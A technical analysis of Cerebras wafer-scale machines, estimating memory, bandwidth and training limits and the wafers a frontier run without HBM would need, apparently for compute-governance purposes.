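Cerebras's first engine, made on a 16 nm process, had 18 GB of SRAM. The second, at 7 nm, had 40 GB. The WSE-3, at 5 nm, has 44 GB, only 10% more, although Xie and colleagues put the growth in logic transistors at about 50%.

A newer process would not add much memory, since TSMC's SRAM cell is no smaller at 2 nm than at 5 nm. The 2 nm memory is still somewhat denser because TSMC trimmed the circuits around the cells, as Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. Lammers puts its density at 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, compared with 32 at 5 nm. If Cerebras moved the same design to 2 nm and its memory capacity grew in proportion, the chip would hold about 52 GB instead of 44 GB.

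Cerebras could also devote more of the wafer to memory, leaving less for arithmetic. Xie and colleagues say that SRAM already takes up half the area. If so, the WSE-3 stores only about 15 megabits per square millimetre of memory area, less than half of what TSMC's densest 5 nm design achieves. This is probably because the memory is split into 900,000 small banks, each with its own access circuits. Larger banks would store more per square millimetre, but the chip could read fewer of them at once, and its speed depends on reading many.

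Even a chip the size of the WSE-3 made entirely of TSMC's 2 nm SRAM, with no processors, would hold about 220 GB, less than the HBM in one Blackwell Ultra package.

The CS-4's faster clock doubles the SRAM bandwidth to about 43 petabytes per second, but the wafer, now called the WSE-3 Turbo, still has 44 GB. Each rack holds three wafers instead of two and draws 125 to 135 kW.

Cerebras advertises 250 petaflops (250 quadrillion operations per second) for each of these wafers. Xie and colleagues found that the corresponding figure for the CS-3, 125 petaflops, assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations. Without skipping, the CS-3 reaches 15.6 petaflops at 16-bit precision, and the CS-4, with twice the clock speed, reaches about 31.

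### Why adding wafers helps less than adding GPUs

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs exchange data at 900 GB/s each, fast enough to split the work of a single layer among them. AMD's server also splits layers this way, with one-eighth of every expert on each of its eight GPUs. The eight GPUs then work as one larger processor, with eight times the memory and memory bandwidth of one GPU.

A CS-3 has twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet connections, or 150 GB/s for the whole wafer. The CS-4 doubles that to 300 GB/s. Loading one 16 GB layer of Kimi K3 at the CS-4's rate would take about 53 milliseconds, while the wafer can read the same layer from its own SRAM in less than a microsecond. Such delays are acceptable in training, for which Cerebras developed weight streaming, but would be too long for a user waiting for the next token.

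Caches have the same problem. Each CS-3 comes with a server that has 6 TB of ordinary DRAM, where Cerebras can store the caches of inactive requests. To generate text from a cache in that DRAM, the machine would have to fetch the whole cache again for every token. At 300 GB/s, fetching the cache of a 256k request on Kimi K3 would take half a millisecond for each of the 24 full-attention layers, which would limit the request to about 80 tokens per second. Chieng gives 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more for caches kept on the wafer.

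That leaves the pipeline, which needs very little bandwidth. The activations for one Kimi K3 token are 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kB at 16 bits. They cross the link in a fraction of a microsecond. Cerebras argues that language models do not need faster links, and for a pipeline this seems right. But extra wafers in a pipeline add memory without making any single layer faster, and every wafer adds a delay. Xie, Shan and Chu give this delay as 5 microseconds on the CS-3. On the CS-4 it is 3 microseconds through a switch, or 2 over a direct link.

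The delays are tolerable for Kimi K3, where 58 direct links add about 0.12 milliseconds per token, but they matter more for the models Cerebras hopes to run next. In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras promises more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, the weights alone would fill 568 wafers, which would cost around $280 million at $500,000 each. Travel between the wafers would take 1.1 milliseconds per token, before any computation. To reach the promised speed, the machines would have to produce more than one token per pass on average, or store the weights in fewer bits.

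Such a model would probably also have layers too large for one wafer. If it had 100 layers, each would take 250 GB and need six wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu consider the CS-4's links too slow to spread one layer's experts over several wafers.

The links are slow because the wafer's 84 fields have to be identical. To add special circuits for external connections at the edge, Cerebras would have to put them in every field, including the 50 that do not touch the edge of the chip. Printing a different pattern around the edge would mean swapping masks partway through a wafer, which Xie and colleagues regard as unworkable.

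The wasted silicon may be a smaller obstacle than the disruption to the grid of cores. Xie and colleagues give an area of 1 to 3 mm² for a high-speed connection circuit at 5 nm. If each circuit carried 100 gigabits per second, as the connections on Nvidia's Groq chip do, two in every field would give the 34 edge fields about 850 GB/s in total, close to the bandwidth of one Blackwell GPU. They would occupy about 1% of the wafer. But every circuit also makes a hole in the grid that data has to go around, and its analogue parts need a buffer zone to protect them from electrical noise. One wafer costs as much as many GPUs, and matching their combined bandwidth would take far more of these holes.

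Cerebras is working with the optics company Ranovus to let data leave from anywhere on the engine's surface, not only from its edge. They want to bond a second wafer, with optical connections, to the engine's face. However, the optical parts are sensitive to temperature and would lie directly against a very hot chip. Fibres would also need to be precisely aligned across hundreds of square centimetres of wafer.

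### Bonding a DRAM wafer to the engine

Cerebras plans to get around the SRAM limit in a similar way, by stacking DRAM on the wafer in its CS-6. It began work on the machine in 2024 and plans to release it after the 2027 CS-5, but has set no date. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) suggests that Cerebras may then reduce the SRAM to make room for more processing circuits.

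A single layer of DRAM covering the engine, at the density of SK Hynix's HBM3 dies, would hold about 920 GB, or 21 times as much as the SRAM. Two wafers could then store the weights of Kimi K3. The 920 GB figure is an upper estimate because connections and spare circuits would take some of the area, but it is consistent with Cerebras's forecast that the CS-6 will need about a tenth as many systems.

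Manufacturing it will be difficult. Factories already bond whole wafers face to face, but they normally cut them afterwards and throw away the bad pieces. Cerebras would have to keep every part of both wafers, so the DRAM and the bonds would need spares and repair circuits as well. The two wafers would also have to stay joined across 215 mm as they heat and expand. Xie and colleagues are concerned about the timing and the feasibility. Heat would also make the DRAM cells lose their charge faster.

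This design would still avoid interposers and ready-made HBM stacks, but Cerebras would need DRAM wafers from a supplier and equipment to bond them, neither of which the WSE-3 requires. Stacking more than one layer of DRAM would probably also require through-silicon vias, as in HBM. An inspector could miss such a machine by counting only finished HBM stacks, but might detect it by tracking DRAM wafers that leave the memory factories.

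### Pairing wafers with HBM machines

Cerebras already uses the other solution, which is to run the two stages of inference on different processors. In the first stage, prefill, the machine processes the whole prompt at once and builds the KV cache. This takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth. In the second stage, decode, it generates the answer token by token and reads the weights again each time, which suits the wafer's fast SRAM. Other processors now do the prefill and send the finished cache to the wafers.

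Cerebras (2026) announced the first such partnership in March, with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and its Trainium chips. In July AMD (2026) and Cerebras announced a version with AMD's Helios racks. By November Cerebras had AMD GPUs working with CS-3s in production, according to *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026). Nvidia joined on 1 December with its GB300 racks.

Talpade reports five times as many tokens per megawatt as CS-3s alone, at the same speed. Cerebras measured this on a 120-billion-parameter model. AMD and Cerebras had predicted a gain of up to five times for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, but they based that on modeling the system rather than testing it.

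This arrangement saves the wafers' time more than their memory. During decode, the wafers hold all the weights and the cache of every active request, so Kimi K3 would still need about 59 wafers and have room for about 185 requests. The HBM machines also need their own copy of the weights.

To free memory on the wafers, Cerebras would have to leave the caches in HBM and let the partner machine handle attention throughout, while the wafers run the experts. Xie, Shan and Chu see this as a way past the 44 GB limit, and Cerebras says it supports this arrangement. But on Kimi K3, each token would cross between the machines twice for each of the 24 full-attention layers. At 3 microseconds per crossing, that adds about 0.14 milliseconds, plus the time the partner takes to read its slower memory. Talpade prefers the split between prefill and decode for the fastest services.

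Either way, an operator who pairs the machines depends on HBM makers again, and for a large amount of memory. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helios rack-scale AI hardware platform at OCP Global Summit 2025* (2025) gives 31 TB of HBM for one Helios rack with 72 GPUs, as much as the SRAM on about 700 wafers. But the pairing is optional, and AWS and Cerebras plan to keep offering wafers that handle both stages. An operator without access to HBM could still serve the same models, but would need about five times as much power for the same output if Talpade's result is typical.

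## How Cerebras machines train models larger than the wafer

Cerebras runs Kimi K3 with all its weights in SRAM. Training it the same way would take about 1,000 wafers, because training needs up to 16 bytes per parameter instead of half a byte. Cerebras therefore trains with weight streaming, which keeps the weights in a separate memory unit, MemoryX, and sends them to the wafers one layer at a time over a network, SwarmX.

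Cerebras introduced the method in August 2021. Until then its machines had held the weights on the wafer and moved the activations past them, according to HPCwire's *Wafer Scale to ‘Brain-Scale’* (2021).

### One training step

Hall, Schreiber and Lie, in *Training Giant Neural Networks Using Weight Streaming on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Systems*, describe the method for a cluster of CS-2s. These machines preceded the CS-3 and have 40 GB of SRAM each. Every training step follows the same cycle:

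1. Each wafer receives its own share of the batch, the set of texts for that step.
2. MemoryX sends out the first layer's weights as 16-bit numbers, and SwarmX copies them to every wafer. Each wafer applies them to its texts and keeps the resulting activations, but not the weights. The other layers follow in order until the forward pass is complete.
3. The wafers measure the error and work backwards through the model. They no longer have the weights, so MemoryX sends each layer a second time. Each wafer uses them and its stored activations to calculate gradients.
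4. The gradients leave the wafers as 32-bit numbers. SwarmX adds them together on the way, so MemoryX receives a single total for each weight.
5. Processors in MemoryX run the optimizer and adjust the weights.

SwarmX is a tree of network nodes. Each node copies weights to as many as four branches below it and adds up the gradients that come back. MemoryX therefore sends and receives the same amount of data for 64 wafers as for one. Every wafer runs the whole model on different texts, so the operator does not have to divide the model among processors. On GPU clusters, operators usually have to divide large models in several ways at once.

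The optimizer can run outside the wafer because it does relatively little computation. Its work grows with the number of weights, while the wafers' work grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens. MemoryX can also send one layer's weights while the wafers are still working on the previous layer. This hides most of the delay, except at the start of a step, when MemoryX must first finish updating the weights.

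### DRAM and flash instead of HBM

MemoryX combines ordinary DRAM with flash, the slower and cheaper memory in solid-state drives. Hall and colleagues give its capacity as 4 TB to 2.4 petabytes. They allow 20 bytes per parameter, 16 for the training state and 4 for a working copy that leaves out zeros, so a trillion-parameter model needs 20 TB. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* also describes MemoryX as storing weights in DRAM.

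HBM would add little here because a CS-2 can receive data at no more than 150 GB/s, about a fiftieth of the bandwidth of the HBM on one B200. Cerebras's claim to train without HBM is therefore valid.

With such a slow link, each wafer has to do a lot of work with every layer it receives. In the forward pass, the wafer performs 2 operations per weight for each token, and each weight arrives as 2 bytes. Suppose that a layer has W weights and the wafer is processing b tokens. If the wafer calculates at F operations per second and receives B bytes per second, the arithmetic takes 2Wb/F seconds and the delivery takes 2W/B seconds. The link keeps up when

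b ≥ F/B.

The backward pass needs twice as much arithmetic and sends out 4 bytes of gradient per weight, which gives the same condition. At the CS-2's peak of 7.5 petaflops, the minimum is

7.5 × 10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10¹¹) = 50,000 tokens per wafer.

W cancels out, so larger layers do not need a larger batch. At peak dense throughput, the CS-3 and CS-4 both need a batch of about 104,000 tokens, because the CS-4 doubles both link speed and arithmetic throughput.

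The activations for all these tokens also take up memory. Hall and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, produces 7.5 TB of activations for a batch of 3.2 million tokens, or 2.3 MB per token. At that rate a CS-2 has room for only about 17,000 tokens, a third of what the link requires at full speed. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes how the machine gets around this limit by moving activations to a server and fetching them back for the backward pass, which saves SRAM but adds traffic.

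### Models trained from start to finish

Dey and colleagues trained models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters on Andromeda, a cluster of 16 CS-2s. The largest run used 12 of the machines and 257 billion tokens. In separate speed tests of 100 steps each, 16 machines were 14.5 to 15.9 times as fast as one. The group reports utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic that a machine achieves, only relative to its smallest model, and by that measure it varied by no more than 8%. The machines therefore lose little speed as models and clusters grow, but we cannot tell from these figures how close any run came to the peak.

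A much larger run produced Jais 2, a pair of models for Arabic and English with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Cerebras developed them with the company Inception and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. According to *Jais 2* (2026), the team trained both models from scratch on up to 64 CS-2s, with about 2.2 trillion tokens of data. The machines belong to Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, two clusters of 64 machines each that Cerebras built with the Emirati company G42. The team reports that 64 machines were close to 64 times as fast as one.

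Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needed

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹² ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations.

That is just under 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs. The count leaves out attention and fine-tuning, which might bring it up to the limit. The model is the largest that Cerebras and its partners are known to have trained from scratch on wafers, though a customer could have trained a larger one privately.

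Most of the fine-tuning also ran on CS-2s. For the last stage, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the team used Nvidia GPUs.

### Training speed compared with GPUs

The next generation of Jais allows a rough comparison, because the team used both kinds of machine and published the hours. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six models. The team did not train them from scratch, but started from finished models in MBZUAI's K2 Horizon family and continued training on about 200 billion tokens. It used CS-2s for two models and GPUs for four, one of which has no logged hours. Dividing six operations per active parameter per token by the logged time gives the rate that each processor sustained:

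| Jais 3 model | Active parameters | Processor | Processor-hours | Petaflops per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B, dense | 0.88 billion | Nvidia H100 | 1,800 | 0.19 |
| 3.7B, dense | 3.78 billion | CS-2 | 3,300 | 0.38 |
| 7B, dense | 6.95 billion | CS-2 | 4,700 | 0.50 |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 4.67 billion | Nvidia H200 | 10,900 | 0.14 |
| 375B, mixture of experts | 23.6 billion | Nvidia H200 | 76,900 | 0.10 |

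On the 7B model, a CS-2 reached about 7% of its peak. Counting attention and the output layer would raise the figure, but not above 10%. The H100 reached about 19% of its peak. One CS-2 did the work of roughly three to five GPUs while drawing up to 23 kW, as much as about 18 H100s in their servers.

This comparison is uncontrolled because the models differ in size and design, the logged hours may include idle time, and the H100 is a newer chip than the one in the CS-2. The cause of the CS-2s' slowdown is also unclear. Weight traffic alone does not explain it, since the link would allow 1.2 petaflops even if a wafer processed only one 8,192-token sequence at a time.

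Training the larger Jais 2 model on 64 CS-2s would have taken about eleven months at the rate of the 7B run, or 22 days at the machines' peak rate.

The team trained its three largest Jais 3 models on GPUs, although Cerebras was again a partner and the CS-2s had already handled a 70-billion-parameter model. The team may have chosen GPUs for speed, but convenience could also explain the choice, since all the GPU runs used the institute's own training software.

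Comparisons based on specifications favour the wafer more. Kundu and colleagues compared the specifications of similarly sized racks without measuring any training runs. They credited two CS-3s with 7.8 times the 16-bit performance of 32 H100s, but they used Cerebras's figure of 125 petaflops per machine, which assumes that the chip skips most operations. Without skipping, the two CS-3s reach 31 petaflops and the 32 H100s reach 32. They also list 108 petaflops for a rack of 24 B200s. Even if half of that figure depended on skipping, the rack would still be faster than the two CS-3s without skipping. TechInsights had already found that the chip in the CS-2 trailed leading GPUs in arithmetic per watt and per unit of area.

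Cerebras claims in its *Prospectus Summary* that many customers have trained models more than ten times faster than on leading GPU systems of the same generation. The summary gives no model sizes or machine counts to support the claim, so it is hard to compare with the Jais figures.

### Adapting the method to mixture-of-experts models

Many large models, such as Kimi K3, are mixtures of experts. With weight streaming, the wafer does not need to store all the experts, but it must still receive the weights of every expert that any token in the batch is routed to. In a large batch, that usually means all of them, and each expert processes only a small share of the tokens.

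The minimum batch therefore grows by the ratio of total to active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. A CS-3 running at its peak would therefore need a batch of about a million tokens per wafer instead of 104,000.

A batch that large is a problem for attention, whose memory use grows with the number of texts and the square of their length. *Batch Tiling on Attention*, by Soboleva, Goffinet and colleagues (November 2025), presents Cerebras's solution. The wafer runs attention on a few texts at a time, then joins the results into one large batch for the experts. A page of the same name in Cerebras's training documentation explains how customers can turn this on.

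Cerebras tested tiling on a single CS-3 with variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B, all with the same number of active parameters. Cerebras' *MoE at Scale* (2026) reports that, without tiling, a model with 128 experts and 8 in use per token ran up to 53% slower than a dense model. With only one expert in use, it ran 86% slower. With tiling, both configurations stayed close to the dense model's speed. Soboleva and colleagues report a gain of up to five times. These were speed tests, and neither publication reports a finished model trained this way.

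GPUs also have trouble with mixture-of-experts models. Cerebras calculates that eight H100s sharing the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B would spend 91% of their expert-layer time exchanging tokens. The calculation assumes that the GPUs never compute and communicate at the same time, so it is probably too pessimistic. Still, in the Jais 3 runs, the H200s sustained only 0.10 petaflops on the largest mixture-of-experts model, about half of what the H100s sustained on a small dense model.

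### The advertised limit of 24 trillion parameters

When Cerebras launched weight streaming, it advertised support for models of up to 120 trillion parameters. Lie (2023), a Cerebras co-founder, repeated the figure for a single CS-2. Kundu and colleagues give a limit of 24 trillion parameters for the CS-3, about 340 times the size of the larger Jais 2 model.

These limits are based only on the capacity of the outside memory and don't account for training time. At 20 bytes per parameter, 120 trillion parameters exactly fill the 2.4 petabytes of the largest MemoryX. Training a dense model with 24 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Cerebras-GPT, would take 7 × 10²⁸ operations. One CS-3 running constantly at its dense peak would need about 140,000 years.

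A single machine can still run very large models for a few steps. Dey and colleagues tested models larger than GPT-3 this way, and Cerebras says one machine can train mixture-of-experts models with a trillion parameters.

This ability is more useful for fine-tuning, which needs the whole model in memory but far less arithmetic than training from scratch. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A CS-3 with 56 TB of outside memory would need 11 hours at its dense peak, or about a week at 7% of that peak. A small operator could therefore modify a frontier-sized open model on one wafer, though one wafer would be far too slow to train such a model from scratch.

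### Why Cerebras moved towards inference

In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras attributes the move to demand. The founders write that the market was not ready for their first two generations of machines and that interest in fast inference grew rapidly in 2025, once models were useful enough for everyday work. In January 2026, the company announced a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of computing capacity.

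Market size alone does not explain the shift. The prospectus cites forecasts that spending on training infrastructure will grow from $185 billion in 2025 to $380 billion in 2029. The part of the inference market open to Cerebras is forecast to grow faster, from $66 billion to $292 billion, but remain smaller.

The wafer also has a greater advantage in inference than in training, because memory bandwidth largely determines inference speed. Training applies each weight to tens of thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic throughput matters more, and a CS-3 has only about as much dense throughput as 16 H100s.

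Cerebras had a commercial reason not to dwell on this in its prospectus, which still presents training as a success and names G42, MBZUAI, GlaxoSmithKline, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Department of Defense among its training customers. MBZUAI was the main source of growth in Cerebras's hardware sales in 2025, yet its institute used Nvidia GPUs for the largest Jais 3 models. Demand probably prompted the move, and Cerebras had little reason to resist it because the wafer's position in training was weaker. Jais 2 shows that no basic technical barrier prevents training on Cerebras machines, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

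Cerebras says operators can switch a cluster between training and inference with simple commands, though training also requires enough MemoryX and SwarmX equipment. 750 megawatts could power as many as 30,000 CS-3s at 25 kW each, while the largest known training run used 64 of the older CS-2s.

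## A calculated case: a frontier training run without HBM

The largest known training run on wafer-scale machines, Jais 2, took just under 10²⁴ operations. Frontier runs are now roughly a thousand times larger, and nobody is known to have attempted one on wafers. The calculations below use published specifications to estimate how many wafers such a run would need and which part of the machine would limit it. No one has tested these estimates on real machines.

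### The run and the model

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the research institute Epoch AI. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months. A run of 10²⁷ operations, one doubling beyond Grok 4, is therefore a reasonable size for 2026, although unpublished runs may be larger.

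Suppose the run lasts 100 days and the machines achieve 40% of their peak arithmetic throughput. Planners often assume about 40% for large GPU clusters, but this is optimistic for wafers, since the CS-2s that trained the 7B Jais 3 model reached about 7%.

Developers rarely disclose the size of their largest models. Xie and colleagues cite Elon Musk's figure of 5 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Opus. The first test uses a dense model with 2 trillion parameters because dense models, which use all their weights for every token, are easier to analyse than mixtures of experts. At six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁷ operations would train it on 83 trillion tokens.

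The model's shape matters for memory. A standard layer has about 12H² weights, where H is the width, meaning how many numbers represent each token between layers. With 128 layers and a width of 36,000, the model has

12 × 128 × 36,000² ≈ 2 × 10¹² weights.

### Why 125 petaflops means about 15.6

A core on the wafer starts a multiplication when a number arrives, and the wafer does not transmit zeros. Hall and colleagues explain that a weight of zero therefore takes up no computing time. Cerebras's advertised 125 petaflops for the WSE-3 is for models in which seven of every eight weights are zero, which leaves 15.6 petaflops for a model without zeros. Nvidia also advertises figures for models with zero weights, but only half of the weights are zero.

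The factor of eight is an estimate by Xie and colleagues. Cerebras has not disclosed a dense figure for the WSE-3, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives 25 dense petaflops for the CS-4, a tenth of the advertised 250. At the same ratio, the CS-3 would reach 12.5 dense petaflops. Cerebras used a ratio of ten for the CS-2, whose dense figure of 7.5 petaflops is public.

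The Next Web cites an estimate of roughly 1.4 GHz for the WSE-3's clock speed. At that speed, each core would perform 12.4 operations per clock cycle if the chip delivers 15.6 petaflops, and 9.9 if it delivers 12.5. Designers would normally choose a number such as 8 or 16, so the clock speed doesn't show which petaflops figure is right. The calculations below use 15.6, and the lower figure would raise the number of machines by a quarter.

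A developer could try to train a model whose weights actually are mostly zero. Hall and colleagues cite research in which removing 90% of a network's weights did not reduce its accuracy. But such a model would need fewer operations, so the advertised figure does not help a machine perform 10²⁷ of them.

### Machines and power

The run has to sustain

10²⁷ / (100 × 86,400 s) = 1.16 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

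At 40% utilisation, the machines need a combined peak of 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 289,000 petaflops.

| Machine | Dense petaflops per wafer | Wafers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-2 (7 nm) | 7.5 | 38,600 | 890 MW |
| CS-3 (5 nm) | 15.6 | 18,500 | 460 MW |
| CS-3, lower estimate | 12.5 | 23,100 | 580 MW |
| CS-4 (5 nm) | 31 | 9,300 | 390–420 MW |
| CS-4, lower estimate | 25 | 11,600 | 480–520 MW |

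The power figures are based on 23 kW for a CS-2, 25 kW for a CS-3 and 125 to 135 kW for a CS-4 rack with three wafers. They exclude chillers, memory units and network equipment. Even so, the 750 megawatts in OpenAI's contract with Cerebras would be enough for the run on either the CS-3 or the CS-4, though OpenAI wants that capacity for inference.

Wafers would save little electricity compared with GPUs. An H100 delivers about 1 dense petaflop, so the same run would take about 289,000 of them. Epoch AI describes a data centre with the computing power of 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 GW. At that ratio, computing power equal to 289,000 H100s would draw about 450 MW.

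If the wafers reached only 7% of their peak, the run would need 106,000 CS-3s and 2.6 GW. This uncertainty is much larger than the disagreement over the dense figure.

### Compute per wafer start

A chip factory can get up to 72 H100-sized dies from one wafer. If all of them worked, they would deliver about 71 dense petaflops, 4.6 times as much as a WSE-3 made from a wafer of the same generation.

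Part of the difference comes from the WSE-3's square shape, which uses about a fifth less of the wafer. The H100 is still 3.6 times as fast as the WSE-3 per square millimetre. One reason is that SRAM takes up half the WSE-3's area. Xie and colleagues also blame its tiny cores, which do less work for their size than a GPU's larger blocks of arithmetic circuits.

Accounting for yield narrows the gap. If a single defect ruined an H100 die, only 44% of dies would work at the defect density reported for TSMC's 5 nm process, and a wafer would deliver about 31 petaflops, as much as a CS-4 wafer delivers at its doubled clock speed. Nvidia sells H100s with some cores disabled, so its actual yield is probably much higher.

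The whole run would take about 4,000 wafers if every H100 die worked, or 9,100 at a yield of 44%. It would take 18,500 wafers with CS-3s or 9,300 with CS-4s, plus a few to replace those that fail. Avoiding HBM and interposers this way therefore takes more wafers from the most advanced logic factories, up to 4.6 times as many with the CS-3. The CS-2 is the better guide for a state without access to a 5 nm process, and it would need 38,600 wafers at 7 nm.

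### The batch that weight streaming needs

Counting petaflops assumes that data reaches the wafers in time. In weight streaming, each wafer receives every weight twice per training step, as a 2-byte number. For a model with P weights and a link of B bytes per second, this takes 4P/B seconds. Meanwhile the wafer performs 6P operations for each of its b tokens. To reach a utilisation of u on a wafer with a peak of F operations per second, it needs

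6Pb/F ≥ u × 4P/B, or b ≥ (2/3) × u × F/B.

For a CS-3, F/B is 15.6 × 10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 104,000, so the minimum is about 69,000 × u tokens per wafer. At 40% utilisation this comes to 27,800 tokens.

The formula assumes that gradients leave the wafer as 16-bit numbers. Cerebras sends them in 32 bits, which doubles the backward pass's time on the link and raises the minimum to 104,000 × u, or 41,700 tokens. The rest of the calculation uses the lower, 16-bit figure because it favours the wafers.

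Every wafer works on different texts, so the batch for the whole cluster is

27,800 × 18,500 ≈ 510 million tokens.

A larger batch averages over more text, which makes each adjustment of the weights more accurate. Beyond the critical batch size, however, the extra accuracy hardly reduces the number of adjustments that training needs, so most of the additional computation is wasted. GPT-3, from 2020, used batches of 3.2 million tokens, according to Hall and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used batches of up to 63 million. A 2026 model could probably use even larger batches, because the critical size tends to grow with the amount of training data, but weight streaming would need batches eight times as large as DeepSeek-V3's largest.

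Faster or more efficient wafers do not solve this. If R is the rate that the whole cluster has to sustain, the number of wafers is R/(uF), and multiplying by the minimum for each wafer gives

total batch ≥ (2/3) × R/B.

u and F cancel out, so the batch size depends only on how fast the run has to go and the speed of each wafer's link. The CS-4's extra petaflops therefore don't change the batch size, but its link is twice as fast, which halves the batch to 260 million tokens.

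The same formula gives the largest run that weight streaming can handle at a known batch size. With a batch of 63 million tokens, a cluster of CS-3s could sustain 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which takes about 2,300 machines at 40% utilisation. In 100 days they would complete 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, about a quarter of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI found that Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶, in February 2025. On these assumptions, weight streaming on CS-3s is nearly two years behind the frontier.

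Hall and colleagues mention that weight streaming can also split each layer among several wafers. If two wafers shared every layer, each would receive only half the weights, and both would work on the same tokens. But they would have to exchange activations about four times per layer. For the 2-trillion-parameter model, these exchanges would use about a quarter of the time available on the link. The minimum batch would fall by only a third, to about 350 million tokens, and splitting layers among three wafers would bring no further gain.

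### Fitting the activations into 44 GB

Weight streaming leaves the wafer's SRAM free for activations, but these take up a lot of memory. A common estimate for a standard layer is 34 bytes of activations per token for each unit of the layer's width. For the model here, that is 1.2 MB per token in each layer, or 157 MB per token across all 128 layers. The 27,800 tokens on each wafer would need 4.4 TB.

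Recomputation reduces this sharply. If the wafer keeps only the input to each layer, it stores 36,000 2-byte numbers per token for each layer, or 9.2 MB per token across all layers. During the backward pass, it runs each layer forward again to recompute the rest. This adds about a third to the arithmetic but no traffic, because the layer's weights have to arrive for the backward pass anyway.

The wafer could save still more memory by keeping the input to only every eleventh layer. It would then have to recompute the other inputs, eleven layers at a time, and receive the weights a third time. The table shows how many tokens would fit if activations filled all 44 GB, and the highest utilisation the link would then allow.

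| Kept for the backward pass | Memory per token | Tokens per wafer | Highest utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intermediate results | 157 MB | 280 | 0.4% |
| One input per layer | 9.2 MB | 4,800 | 7% |
| One input per eleven layers | 1.7 MB | 26,500 | 25% |

None of these reaches 40%. But the wafer can keep the stored inputs in outside memory until it needs them, as Cerebras machines already do. With one input per layer, the wafer would send out 9.2 MB per token and fetch it back later. Each transfer would take about 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 1.9 milliseconds for the token's arithmetic. The inputs would fill 256 GB of ordinary DRAM per wafer, a small part of the 6 TB in the server that now comes with each CS-3.

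The wafer would still have to hold the intermediate results of the layer it is working on, which take up to 34 GB for 27,800 tokens. These fit with little room to spare. Memory therefore does not prevent weight streaming at this scale, as long as the operator accepts a third more arithmetic.

### Why mixture-of-experts models make it worse

In a mixture-of-experts model, the minimum batch grows in proportion to the ratio of total to active parameters. If the model had eight times as many total parameters as it used per token, the minimum would rise from 510 million tokens to 4.1 billion. At Kimi K3's ratio of 27, it would rise to 14 billion, and a run of 83 trillion tokens would allow only about 6,000 weight updates.

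Cerebras's batch tiling does not remove this problem, because it only makes room in memory for the larger batch. One machine can use a batch of a million tokens without harm, but if 18,500 machines each do the same, the total batch is 18.5 billion tokens. Cerebras's training documentation also describes a way to compress activations, but it increases speed by only about 10%.

Cerebras suggests that operators could also spread the experts across several wafers, as they do with GPUs. Each wafer would then receive fewer weights, but tokens would have to travel to their experts and back. With Kimi K3's experts spread across eight CS-3s, moving the tokens would take more than twice as long as the arithmetic at 40% utilisation, even if each token crossed to each wafer only once per layer.

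### Keeping the weights on the wafers

Operators could avoid streaming by leaving the weights in SRAM and passing activations from wafer to wafer, as Cerebras does for inference. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state for each copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model takes 32 TB, which would fill the SRAM of 727 wafers and leave no room for activations.

A better arrangement keeps only the 16-bit weights and gradients on the wafers and puts the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter in outside DRAM. The weights and gradients take 8 TB. Each layer needs 62 GB, which is too much for one wafer but can be split about equally across three. One wafer holds the attention part, and the other two each hold half of the feed-forward part, the large block of weights that follows attention. A copy of the model then takes 384 wafers, each with about 21 GB of weights and gradients and 23 GB left for activations.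 The 18,500 wafers would hold 48 copies.

The link is fast enough for a dense model. Each wafer has 5 microseconds per token at 40% utilisation. The busiest wafers would receive and send about 216 kB per token over the forward and backward passes, which takes 1.4 microseconds. Once per step, the copies would also have to add up their gradients and fetch new weights. This exchange takes about 0.2 seconds, and a step lasts 6.5 seconds with a batch of 63 million tokens.

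The pipeline's weakness is idle time. At the start of a step, the last wafer waits for the first tokens to reach it, and at the end the wafers run out of work one after another. If S wafers process M pieces of text, the idle share is about

(S − 1) / (M + S − 1).

With a batch of 63 million tokens, each copy of the model processes 1.3 million. Splitting these into whole texts of 8,192 tokens makes 160 pieces and would leave the wafers idle about 70% of the time. Using pieces of 1,024 tokens would reduce the idle time to 23%.

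Wafers are well suited to such small pieces. GPUs need large ones because they must do a lot of arithmetic with each weight they read from HBM. Xie and colleagues calculate that a WSE-3 needs only 0.74 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, while the figure for GPUs is rising above 1,000. Hall and colleagues write that the wafer can work efficiently on one training example at a time. But cutting a text into pieces complicates the software, because attention connects each piece to all the earlier ones.

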